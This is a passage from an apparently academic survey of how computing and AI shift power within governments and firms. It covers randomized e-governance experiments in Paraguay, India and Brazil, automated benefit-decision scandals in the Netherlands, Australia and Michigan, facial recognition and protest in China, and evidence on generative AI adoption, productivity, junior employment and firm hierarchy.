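
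### Markets and governments

Kraemer and King pointed out that governments rarely face this kind of competition, because a government cannot collapse without seriously harming the people who depend on it. Government managers therefore have less to fear from using computers badly, or using them mainly to protect their own positions.

Kmart fell behind the better-equipped Wal-Mart, and Old City, the Californian city that had neglected its computing, fell behind New City. Kmart's customers could shop at Wal-Mart, and Kmart went bankrupt. New City could not use its far better budget system to take over Old City's residents. Some of those residents could move away, and Old City's voters could elect a different council, but the new council would inherit the same departments, most of the same staff and the same computers.

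## States, officials and citizens: field experiments and automated decisions, 2000 to 2023

Residents can rarely switch governments, so how their own government uses computers matters a great deal to them. The Irvine researchers could only infer that use from the applications that cities bought. After 2000, economists began persuading governments to introduce new systems in some randomly chosen places before others, which gave them a comparison that the studies of city halls lacked. Because the places were chosen at random, a later difference between them and the rest was probably due to the system.

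Many of these experiments took place in poorer countries, where ministries often know little about what their local staff do or where the money goes. The experiments measured visits, wages and theft, which are easier to observe than influence is.

### Phones for farm advisers in Paraguay

Paraguay's agriculture ministry employs advisers who visit farms, diagnose problems and put farmers in touch with cooperatives and specialists. Each adviser works with about 80 farmers, far from anyone who could check on the visits. In 2014, the ministries of planning and agriculture gave some advisers GPS phones that let a local supervisor see where they were and how long they stayed. There was not enough money to give every adviser a phone, so the ministries could decide who got one or leave the choice to the supervisors, who knew the advisers personally.

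In *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021) asked the supervisors of 46 larger offices to name the half of their advisers who should get phones first if the goal was to make advisers work harder. They then randomly chose offices where every adviser would get a phone and offices where none would, whatever the supervisor had said. This let them measure the effect of phones separately for the advisers whom supervisors had picked and for those they had passed over.

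Without phones, 27 percent of farmers had seen their adviser in the past week. Phones raised that share by about 6 percentage points. Visits did not get noticeably shorter, and farmers were somewhat more satisfied. Supervisors, who also have farmers to visit, received phones too but made no more visits than before. This suggests that the phones increased advisers' visits because they allowed monitoring, not because they made the job easier.

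Phones raised visits by about 15 points among the advisers whom supervisors had picked and had no significant effect on the others. The supervisors evidently knew something useful about their staff that was hard to write down, since age, sex, personality tests and a memory test together explained little of whom they chose.

Whether it pays to let supervisors choose depends on how many phones there are and on what the ministry knows. If every adviser gets one, there is nothing to choose. If the ministry hands them out at random to a share *m* of advisers, the average gain across all advisers is *m* times the average effect of a phone, which Dal Bó and colleagues put at 6.4 points in these calculations. With phones for 75 percent of advisers, that is 0.75 × 6.4 = 4.8 points. Supervisors do better because they put the most responsive advisers first and leave out some who would work less if someone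 watched them. But a ministry could do better still by running a small trial, finding out which kinds of adviser respond, and equipping those first:

| Who decides which advisers get phones | Share of advisers with phones | Average gain in farmers visited |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody (random choice)** | 75% | 4.8 points |
| **Supervisors** | 75% | 7.7 points |
| **Ministry, after a trial** | 70% | 9.0 points |

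A ministry that knew only how far each adviser had to travel would do worse than the supervisors.

The last row of the table is the least certain. The researchers derived the ministry's rule from the same 94 advisers they tested it on, so a real ministry applying it to other advisers would make more mistakes. The supervisors may also have been biased. All but one were registered with the governing party, and they were less likely to put fellow members under surveillance. J-PAL's *Using GPS-enabled Cellphones to Monitor Agricultural Extension Agents in Paraguay*, a summary by the research network that supported the study, suggests such bias as one reason a ministry might choose better than supervisors.

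Dal Bó and colleagues expect the case for delegation to weaken as technology gives a ministry the information its supervisors already have. By contrast, Bloom and colleagues had found that planning software was associated with more authority for plant managers. The difference may be that the phones, like the trip recorders in trucks, gave superiors information about workers.

Farmers got more visits because of the phones. The advisers lost some freedom and got no extra pay for the extra work. Supervisors gained a way to watch their staff, but the study also showed how a ministry might manage without the supervisors' judgment. The planning ministry gained too, though nobody had set out to study that. According to J-PAL, it was so impressed by the results that it moved monitoring resources from the agriculture ministry to its own social programs, all of which began to monitor their field staff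 the same way.

### Smartcards and fingerprints in India

India promises every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. The national government pays most of the cost, but local officials record who worked and for how long, and for years they stole a good part of the wages. Some of the workers they recorded did not exist, and they overstated the earnings of others. An official might report 150 rupees in wages for a worker who had earned 100, pay the worker 90 and keep the other 60.

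The state government of Andhra Pradesh set out to stop this with smartcards. Previously, workers collected their wages from a post office that was often far away, and many let an official keep their passbooks and withdraw the cash for them. Under the new system, a bank hired a local woman to make the payments in the village. She scanned the worker's fingerprint, compared it with the card and printed a receipt. For *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar persuaded the state to choose by lottery the order in which 157 subdistricts, with 19 million people, would switch.

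Two years later, only about half of payments in the subdistricts that went first used the new system. Households there still earned 24 percent more from the program than households in the subdistricts that were waiting, although the government spent the same amount in both. Officials had been taking the difference. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that theft fell by about 41 percent, or $38.5 million a year in the areas studied, compared with running costs of about $4 million. Workers were also paid at least five days sooner, and 90 percent of those who had used the cards preferred them to the old system.

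The new paymasters sped up payments for everyone in villages that had switched, with or without a card. The cards reduced theft, but only for people who had them. Anyone without a card could still collect wages by signing a paper list, so the state gave up some possible savings to make sure people got paid.

A later experiment by the same researchers found a much worse outcome for claimants. The Indian state of Jharkhand began requiring people who collected subsidized food to pass a fingerprint check linked to their national identity number. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports that corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million people with a legitimate claim lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. According to a 2020 version of the study, the fingerprint check did not reduce theft by itself, and it cut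 benefits by about 10 percent for people who had not yet linked an identity number. Theft fell only when the state also began using the electronic records to decide how much grain each shop should get. Shopkeepers then passed part of the shortfall on to their customers.

The economist Jean Drèze and colleagues replied in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that the researchers' own summary of these findings was misleading. They argued that the fingerprint check caused hardship without any benefit, and that the stricter accounting did not last long enough to change that conclusion. Both sides accept that people with a right to food went without it, but they disagree about how much weight to give a brief fall in theft. After a decade of work in both states, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar advised governments to keep an offline way of paying people and to put the claimant's experience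 ahead of savings.

Two state governments used fingerprints to combat the same kind of theft, and poor people gained in Andhra Pradesh but lost in Jharkhand. The programs differed, so the comparison is imperfect. But Andhra Pradesh was strongly committed to its work program and designed its system to get wages to workers, and the result in Jharkhand depended heavily on how the state handled people whose details were missing.

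### Cutting out the middle in Bihar

Bihar ran the same work program as Andhra Pradesh, but its government targeted a different group of officials. Village councils there received money in advance. When it ran out, they asked the block office for more, the block passed the request to the district, and the district decided when to pay. Refilling a village's account took three months on average. Each official along the way could demand a share, and village heads guessed that officials took 21 to 30 percent of the program's spending this way.

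The state had already ordered districts to send money automatically whenever a village's balance fell below 100,000 rupees, but the districts carried on bargaining as before. So in September 2012, the state took the decision away from them. A village official could now enter workers' names and the wages they were due, and the state's computer would release the money without approval from the block or the district.

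The reform could have increased theft, because village officials who no longer had to share with their superiors would keep more of what they stole. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020), in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, tested its effect by randomly choosing which of 195 blocks, with 33 million people, got the new system. One of them, Santhosh Mathew, had helped design the reform as a senior official in Bihar. Spending fell by 24 percent in the blocks with the new system. A separate survey of nearly 10,000 households found no fall in the number of people working or in what they earned, so most of the money saved had probably been stolen before. The official list contained fewer people who could not be found in the census, and the officials who ran the program declared less wealth, though the wealth estimate is imprecise.

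Workers in Bihar gained almost nothing from the reform, unlike those in Andhra Pradesh. It changed how money reached the village, but workers were still paid the same way. The government kept the savings, and wages arrived later because village officials first had to travel to the block office to type in the names.

The state dropped the system after seven months because the officials who lost money lobbied hard against it. At that point, the only available figures showed lower spending and slower payments, so district officials could plausibly argue that the reform was wrecking the program. The household survey that countered this argument came later. In 2015, the national ministry used the full results to argue successfully for a similar system across India. Banerjee and colleagues found that the national system cut spending on wages by 19 percent, and that the cut lasted for years.

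Something similar nearly happened in Andhra Pradesh. Local officials tried to influence whom the banks hired, and passed complaints about the cards on to politicians far more readily than praise. The state almost scrapped the project in 2013, and kept it partly because the researchers showed that workers liked it.

These cases support the weaker version of the reinforcement thesis, since state governments ordered the systems and lower-level officials lost out. They give less support to the claim that computing preserved the existing distribution of power. Bihar's state government had always been formally in charge, but the districts had ignored its orders and controlled the money in practice until the computer system bypassed them. The districts also had power that didn't depend on controlling the computing, since they got the system switched off without having any say over its design.

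This evidence is also biased, because economists can only run such an experiment if the central government agrees, and it is more likely to agree when it expects to gain. Systems that a ministry would have disliked, such as one that let villagers audit the ministry, were less likely to get a trial. The experiments may therefore overstate how often the center gains.

### Voting machines in Brazil

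Brazilian voters benefited from a system that nobody had ordered mainly to help them. Until 1994, they chose a state legislator by writing a name or a five-digit number on a paper ballot that carried only written instructions. São Paulo had 1,265 candidates for its state legislature in 1998. Almost a quarter of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note, and a quarter or more of the ballots for state legislator were blank or unusable.

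The federal court that runs elections developed a voting machine to count votes faster and more cheaply. Voters typed a candidate's number on a telephone-style keypad, saw the candidate's photograph and confirmed their choice. The machine displayed a warning if the number matched no candidate.

Brazil did not have enough electronic voting machines for the whole country in 1998, so the electoral court sent them to municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. Towns just above and just below that cutoff are similar, so researchers can compare them almost as if the machines had been assigned at random. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, found that the machines raised the share of valid votes by about 12 percentage points, from 78 percent. Turnout did not change, so the gain came from counting more of the votes people cast. It was about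 15 points where illiteracy was high and 9 where it was lower, and left-wing parties won a somewhat larger share of the vote.

Fujiwara then asked whether governments treated these voters differently. States with many large towns got most of their machines in 1998, while states with many small ones waited until 2002. Health spending rose faster in the first group after 1998 and in the second after 2002. Over eight years, the change in voting raised the share of state budgets spent on health care by 3.4 percentage points, an increase of about a third. Mothers with little schooling made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies, while nothing changed for better-educated mothers, who mostly used private doctors. This part of the study compares only 27 states, so its results are less certain than those from the comparison of towns, but the timing would be hard to explain another way.

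The designer of the machine later called the drop in spoiled ballots a surprise. The drop does not fit the reinforcement thesis well, since poor voters had no say in the design and gained the most. However, they already had a legal right to vote, which they had been unable to use properly. It probably also helped that the system belonged to a court rather than to anyone running for office. A governor whose support came from educated voters would have had less reason to introduce the machine.

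### When the computer makes the decision

All of these systems left the decision with a person. But by then, governments in rich countries had begun to let computers decide who got a benefit or a fine. In 2002, the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how this affected officials, using student grants and traffic fines as examples. Political scientists call the staff who deal directly with the public "street-level bureaucrats", and had long known that they make policy in small ways by being strict with one applicant and lenient with another. Bovens and Zouridis argued that computers first turned these staff into "screen-level bureaucrats", who filled in forms that guided their decisions, and then eliminated most of their jobs. The people who turn the law into software then make the choices that thousands of clerks used to make.

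Moving decisions from clerks to software could help citizens, because a clerk who dislikes someone can no longer hold up that person's file. But a software mistake affects everyone's cases, not just one clerk's, and the designers never meet the people concerned. Bovens and Zouridis worried that designers were in effect making law without supervision.

In *More than a digital system*, a comparison of benefit systems in the Netherlands and Michigan, Giest and Klievink (2022) cite studies in which officials keep some discretion because many applicants do not fit the system's categories. On this view, the system handles most cases and officials handle the exceptions, which makes it harder to see who decided what. How much protection this discretion gives depends on whether officials can recognize an exception and are free to act on it.

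The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked later whether they had been entitled to it. After a fraud scandal in 2013, it checked much more strictly. A risk model scored applications, using whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as one factor, and those with high scores went to an official who was not told why the score was high. If the official found a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, the authority demanded the whole year's allowance back, which could run to tens of thousands of euros. Families lost homes and jobs in what became known as the childcare benefits affair. By the mid-2020s, the government had recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims.

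The software was only part of the cause. The tax authority demanded all-or-nothing repayments because of how it read the law, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. Some of the worst treatment began with officials' own suspicions of particular childcare agencies. The model was used to select whom to suspect, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the use of nationality had been discriminatory. All this came out only through persistent work by a lawyer, several journalists and two members of parliament. Parliament held an inquiry, and the government promised each victim at least €30,000. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister's party again won the most seats in the election two months later.

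Australia's "Robodebt" is a clearer case of a decision by computer. From 2015, the government compared the income welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax office records. It divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's true income in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The annual total is A$26,000, so the system would count A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 without earnings. It would then calculate that the person had A$13,000 in unreported income and send a demand for repayment.

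Staff had used such averages before, but had usually checked with employers first. Now the recipient had to prove the computer's calculation wrong, often with payslips from years earlier. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them.

Recipients could appeal, but for years a successful appeal helped only the person who brought it. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled in 2017 that debts calculated in this way had no legal basis. The department did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method, and the department kept using it on everyone else. When a recipient brought a test case in the Federal Court, the department reduced her debt to zero. It conceded a second case in November 2019, then agreed to refunds and a settlement. After a change of government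 in 2022, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Michigan's unemployment agency let its software decide whether people had committed fraud. Giest and Klievink write that the agency also let go roughly a third of the staff who dealt directly with the public. A state review of more than 22,000 of the software's fraud findings from 2013 to 2015 concluded that 93 percent were wrong. The agency put people back into these decisions and created new jobs to oversee the system. The state later paid $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

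In all three places, people eventually got the system stopped through courts, legislatures and the press. Most victims got at least some money back, whereas the Indian claimants who lost their food rations had few ways to recover them. But the remedy in the three places took years, and until then citizens had the burden of proof while the government held the money. Front-line staff were best placed to notice the error early, but the new systems had removed them or taken away their authority to act.

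### Facial recognition and protest in China

Citizens can also use cheap technology against officials. In *Data science, artificial intelligence and the third wave of digital era governance*, Dunleavy and Margetts (2023) give the example of the teenager whose phone video contradicted the Minneapolis police's first account of George Floyd's death and became key evidence against four officers. The video mattered because prosecutors and a court could act on it. In China, the state does most of the recording, and citizens have much weaker means of holding it to account.

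In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman asked whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government control unrest. They identified facial recognition purchases among nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and matched them by place and date with about 9,000 protests and other incidents reported in the news. Local governments bought more of the technology in the months after unrest in their area.

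Protests tend to die down anyway, so a decline after police bought facial recognition would not be enough to show that the purchases worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore used changes in the weather, which is unrelated to what the police own but affects protest, since people are more likely to protest on a dry day than in a storm. They found that good protest weather led to less additional unrest where the police had already bought more facial recognition, and they take this as evidence that the technology suppressed protest.

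The companies that won the government contracts produced about 49 percent more software in the two years after their first contract than before it. Some of that software was for commercial customers, and the companies also became more likely to export. If this is right, the government pays for better AI because it fears protest, and the better AI makes protest more difficult.

The result for the companies is easier to trust than the result for protest. The count of incidents comes from news reports, which Chinese authorities censor. A city that buys cameras may also get better at keeping protests out of the news, which would make the drop in unrest look larger than it was. Police who bought facial recognition often bought ordinary cameras too, and may have changed their tactics, so the software may not explain the whole decline. Some protesters may have gone to towns with fewer cameras instead.

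Fewer local protests do not necessarily mean a more secure regime. The Communist Party had held power for more than sixty years before these systems existed, and most local protests in China are about land, wages or pollution rather than who governs. The study does show that local officials bought a technology in response to a threat and apparently got the result they wanted, which is as direct a case of reinforcement as any in this literature. But it covers only China, so we cannot tell from it how much less officials would have gained if residents had been able to vote them out or sue.

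## Generative AI in organizations, 2023 to 2026

Generative AI entered many organizations before anyone in charge had decided to buy it, unlike the facial recognition that Chinese local governments bought for a clear purpose. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with a web browser could ask it to draft a letter or fix some code. Many employees did so without telling their employers, which a city clerk could not have done with a mainframe.

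Control of computing decisions may still matter when employees use generative AI themselves, because an employee who uses a tool does not necessarily gain from it and may have no say in what the organization does with it later. For example, a trainee might use a chatbot to write twice as many reports for the same pay, and the firm might then decide that it needs fewer trainees. There is now good evidence on who uses generative AI, mixed evidence on who gains from it, and still little evidence on who decides how organizations use it.

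### Large firms and junior staff

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, had unusually detailed records because OpenAI itself produced the study. Three of the five authors work there, and the other two were paid contractors. OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that businesses use its products widely, but an outsider could hardly have linked millions of messages to the job titles of the people who sent them. The study covers ChatGPT Enterprise, a version that employers buy and administer for their staff. Among American public companies, the buyers were much larger than the rest:

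| Median in 2024 | Companies with ChatGPT Enterprise | Other public companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue** | $2.3 billion | $210 million |
| **Employees** | 2,934 | 424 |
| **Market value** | $5.0 billion | $316 million |
| **Research and development** | $113 million | $10 million |

Even within an industry, the top 5 percent of companies by revenue were about 11 percentage points more likely than the others to adopt the product in a given year. By 2021, before ChatGPT existed, adopters had also invested more per employee in research and in their sales and administrative organization, so the chatbot cannot have caused that difference. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that generative AI may at first reinforce the differences between firms, as AI investment seems to have done in the 2010s.

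This comparison covers only one product, though. It leaves out customers of another plan that OpenAI sells to smaller businesses. Some of the other companies probably bought their AI from a competitor.

Surveys of businesses of every size show a smaller gap. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the bureau's six most recent surveys in the fall of 2026. About 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 23 percent of firms with one to four employees. The smallest firms were slightly more likely to use AI than those with five to nineteen employees. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), use grew between December and May only among firms with 20 or more employees. Fewer than 20 percent of the smallest firms were using AI in May, so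 they seem to have caught up somewhat since then.

These surveys count a firm that tried a chatbot once the same as one that runs its accounts with AI agents. Large firms seem to be further ahead in the more demanding uses. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40 percent of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22 percent.

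Other estimates of adoption can seem contradictory. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. The two figures differ partly because firms that use AI employ more people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that weighting firms by employment raises the adoption rate from 18 to 32 percent. It also reports that employees sometimes use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it.

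People at every level used ChatGPT Enterprise in the firms that had bought it. Chatterji and colleagues studied 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organizations six months after adoption. At the average firm, managers and directors made up about 24 percent of weekly active users, executives 10 percent, and early-career staff and trainees 7 percent. But the early-career users sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer than average. The researchers did not know how many people each firm employed at each level, so they could not tell whether a trainee was more likely than a director to use the product at all.

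Message counts are also a poor measure of influence. Executives used ChatGPT relatively more for overviews of a topic, facts and figures, and legal questions, while junior staff used it more to produce things. An executive who reads a trainee's AI-assisted report may gain more from it than the trainee does, like the chief executives of 1975 with their computer reports.

### Faster novices, little change in pay

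The best-known study of generative AI at work found that the least experienced people gained the most. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer support agents at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour. Novices and less skilled agents improved by roughly 30 percent, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

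The developers had trained the assistant on past conversations and given extra weight to those of the best agents, so its suggestions to novices drew on what their most skilled colleagues had written. Customers also asked to speak to a manager less often. In Garicano's terms, the assistant reduced the information cost, and the agents settled more problems themselves. But the best agents had supplied the knowledge that made their colleagues more like them, and the researchers ask whether employers should pay workers for such data.

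This differs from the usual pattern, in which computers went first to people who were already ahead. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas notes that workplace studies tend to show larger gains for less skilled workers, while data for the whole economy favor skilled and well-paid ones. Imas suggests that the results differ because researchers or employers usually decide who gets the AI in a study, while elsewhere people with more skill and experience may be more likely to take it up. A related essay by Imas, *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, adds that many workplaces lack the training and encouragement from managers that would help less skilled and less experienced workers benefit.

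Higher output does not necessarily lead to higher pay. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, including teachers, accountants and programmers, and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. Users said they saved about 3 percent of their working time, and most of them spent it on other work. Two years after ChatGPT's release, neither earnings nor hours had changed measurably in any occupation, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent. Only 3 to 7 percent of the workers' productivity gains had led to higher pay.

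Most executives had not noticed any gains from AI for employers to keep. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had affected neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Both studies mostly cover the years when people used AI as a chatbot. AI agents can now do work that takes a skilled person a day or more, so the gains, and the conflict over dividing them, may become much larger.

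### Fewer jobs for beginners

Novices can benefit from an AI assistant at work only if they are hired. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for firm-wide changes. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The data came from ADP, a company that processes pay for millions of Americans. Customer service thus appears in both sets of results, with novices gaining the most at one company and young workers' relative employment falling nationwide.

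*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in American startups. Startups whose tasks were more exposed to generative AI cut jobs, mainly junior ones, within two quarters of ChatGPT's release. The people who lost these jobs were out of work for longer and moved to lower-paid positions. The startups became more productive and raised money faster. Investors spread their money over more and smaller investments, and new companies offset the jobs lost at existing ones. The founders of those new companies gained, but the offset in total employment does not help a junior employee who has taken a pay cut.

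Technology companies had other reasons to stop hiring beginners. They had expanded quickly during the pandemic, and from 2022 higher interest rates made money scarcer. Burleigh (2026), in *AI start-ups are snubbing entry-level talent in favor of Silicon Valley men*, reports that people aged 21 to 25 made up 15 percent of the staff of large public technology companies in January 2023 and 6.8 percent in August 2025. Any long hiring freeze would produce such a drop, because 25-year-olds turn 26 and nobody replaces them. The ADP study's results are harder to explain this way, because it compared workers of different ages in the same firms and also found the decline in AI-exposed occupations outside the technology industry.

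These losses barely show up in surveys of all businesses. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 that asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. About 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent reported a decrease, and the rest reported no change. Most of these firms were not yet using AI, so the results provide little evidence about those that were. A firm that keeps its headcount steady but hires an experienced engineer instead of two graduates over several years would probably also report no change.

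### Workers' share of the national income

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that the year was on track to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929. AI came into wide business use during the same period, so many people suspect a connection.

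AI could have lowered labor's share of income without replacing any workers. Chip makers and data centers earn a great deal per employee, so they pay out a small part of their income as wages. If 1 percent of national income moves from firms that spend 51 percent of their income on pay to firms that spend 15 percent, labor's national share falls by about 0.4 percentage points. The shift of business to superstar firms lowered the share in the same way. Gross domestic income also includes depreciation, which is high in data centers full of expensive chips and could lower labor's share further.

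There is less support for the idea that AI pushed labor's share below half by replacing workers. The share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT. If firms had replaced many workers without producing less, output per hour should have risen unusually fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), put the rise over the year to the third quarter at the low end of the range for the past two years. Employers could still be using the threat of AI to hold down raises. That would not show up in productivity, so testing it would require data on individual firms and their pay.

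### Who decides how a firm uses AI

A worker who asks a chatbot for help with a letter chooses the task and checks the answer. A company can also connect a model to its software so that every customer complaint goes to the model automatically, without an employee deciding to use it. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that 77 percent of businesses' use of Anthropic's Claude models through such connections was automation, in which the user hands over a task rather than working on it with the model. The figure was about half in Anthropic's ordinary chat product. Anthropic sells the models, and the figures date from August 2025, before much of the recent growth in agents.

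Who loses a job may depend on how a firm uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* compared firms that had built AI into many business functions, such as marketing or customer service, with firms where employees used it for many of their own tasks. AI had reduced employment in only about 2 percent of firms. These reductions were more common in firms that had built AI into more functions and invested more in changing their operations. After accounting for these factors, the study found no significant link between employees' own use and job losses.

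This is roughly what we would expect if control of computing decisions mattered, because the losses vary with the uses that managers choose. It does not prove that control matters, since a firm that already wants to cut jobs may invest in AI for that purpose. Two-thirds of the firms that used AI said they used it only to help people with their tasks.

Employees' own use of AI also depends on their employers. In the Danish study, 83 percent of workers used chatbots where the employer encouraged it and 47 percent where it did not. For *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026) held workshops with 15 designers of apps and websites in the United States, Canada and South Korea. The designers weighed the time AI saved against the skills they might lose, but compliance rules and organizational habits limited their choices. The sample is too small to show how common this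 is. Employees can often start using AI on their own, but the organization can forbid it, require it, or automate the task they used it for.

### AI in the hierarchy

In Garicano's model, technology makes learning or asking easier. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs instead let AI take a person's place in the hierarchy. Their AI can do whatever a human with a certain level of knowledge can do, either as a worker or as a manager. The effects on the organization depend on which level the AI has reached:

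| | AI that knows as much as a worker | AI that knows as much as a manager |
|---|---|---|
| **Who changes jobs** | The best workers become managers | The weakest managers become workers |
| **Firms with managers become** | Smaller and more centralized | Larger and more decentralized |

In the first case, AI creates more managers because it becomes worth paying more people to handle the problems that cheap AI workers cannot solve. These new managers know less than the old ones and run smaller firms. In the second case, AI takes over the easier managerial work, and the people it displaces become unusually capable workers who need less help.

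We can use the model to work out what a manager of AI workers would earn. Problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1. An AI with knowledge z solves the share z of them, and a manager with knowledge m solves the share m. Each solved problem is worth 1. Each question takes h of the manager's time, so one manager can supervise 1/[h(1 − z)] AI workers. Because anyone can rent an AI and run it alone to earn z, competition drives the rent up to z. The manager receives what is left:

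w = (m − z) / [h(1 − z)]

Suppose a manager can solve 0.9 of the problems and h is 0.5. Working alone, she earns 0.9. With an AI that can solve 0.5 of the problems, she supervises four AI workers and earns 1.6. If the AI improves to 0.8 and she still supervises it, she has ten AI workers but earns only 1.0, because the AI can now do most of what her firm once paid her for.

In the model, the people who gain are always at one end of the range of knowledge: the most knowledgeable when AI's knowledge is limited, and the least knowledgeable when AI's knowledge is extensive and asking for help is costly. The customer support study looks more like the second case, since the assistant helped novices most. But the model assumes that every firm can rent the same AI in a competitive market, and, like Garicano's, it leaves out office politics. The rent goes to the owners of the computing power, who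 get little attention in the model.

Startups can organize themselves around AI from the beginning. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared startups that build AI into their products and operations to other startups of the same age and industry. The AI-native firms were 25 percent smaller. Their share of engineers was 13 percent higher, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 percent lower. Their hierarchies were about half a level shallower, yet investors valued them about as highly as the others.

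The size difference comes from a sample of nearly 2,900 companies that went through the startup program Y Combinator. The difference was only 12 percent in a much broader sample of venture-backed companies, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* Founders who expect to need few people may be the ones who choose to build AI products, so the technology may not explain the whole difference.

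These startups are small, like the firms in Ide and Talamàs's first case, but they have fewer managers rather than more. Job titles may partly explain this. An engineer who directs several AI agents and fixes their mistakes does the work of a manager in the model, but appears in the employment data as an engineer. We therefore cannot tell from these records whether authority has spread to more people or is concentrated among a few senior engineers. According to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*, the people in these jobs are especially likely to be men, to live in Silicon Valley and to have attended elite universities.

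Leavitt and Whisler's forecast would come true only if established firms removed the middle managers they have, because a new company that never hires any takes power from nobody inside it. Amazon announced about 14,000 office job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, and each time it said it wanted fewer layers. But after the first round, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that AI was not really the reason, at least not yet, and blamed the layers the company had added as it grew. AI could be helping Amazon make cuts that have other causes, as computers did at Energy Inc. and New City, but layoffs at one company are weak evidence about AI's effect on management.

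AI seems to have given some power to specialists at one large public institution. *Navigating power dynamics in the public sector through AI-driven algorithmic decision-making* (2025) draws on 30 interviews with operational managers and data analysts there. AI created tension between the managers, the analysts who served the whole organization, and "hybrid" analysts who worked within particular departments. The hybrid analysts were becoming more influential because they understood both the technology and how the institution worked.

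This gives some support to the old prediction that technicians would gain power, but technical skill was not enough by itself, since the central analysts had it too. The study recommends building up skills elsewhere so that the institution depends less on the hybrid analysts. Their advantage may also fade as AI gets easier to use, because a manager who can query the data in plain English needs an analyst less, unless the analyst also knows which figures the institution records badly.

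### The suppliers

The Irvine researchers could mostly ignore computer manufacturers because a city that had bought or leased a mainframe decided what to run on it and which officials saw the results. A firm that uses a leading AI model usually sends its work to the supplier's computers, and the supplier can change the model, raise the price or refuse to serve the firm. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operated. Suppliers therefore control some computing decisions that organizations used to make themselves.

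Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It still made an operating loss of $567 million and had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. Few newcomers could raise such sums. Much of the money goes to older companies that own data centers, such as Amazon and Microsoft. Bloomberg puts the total commitments of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at more than $3 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

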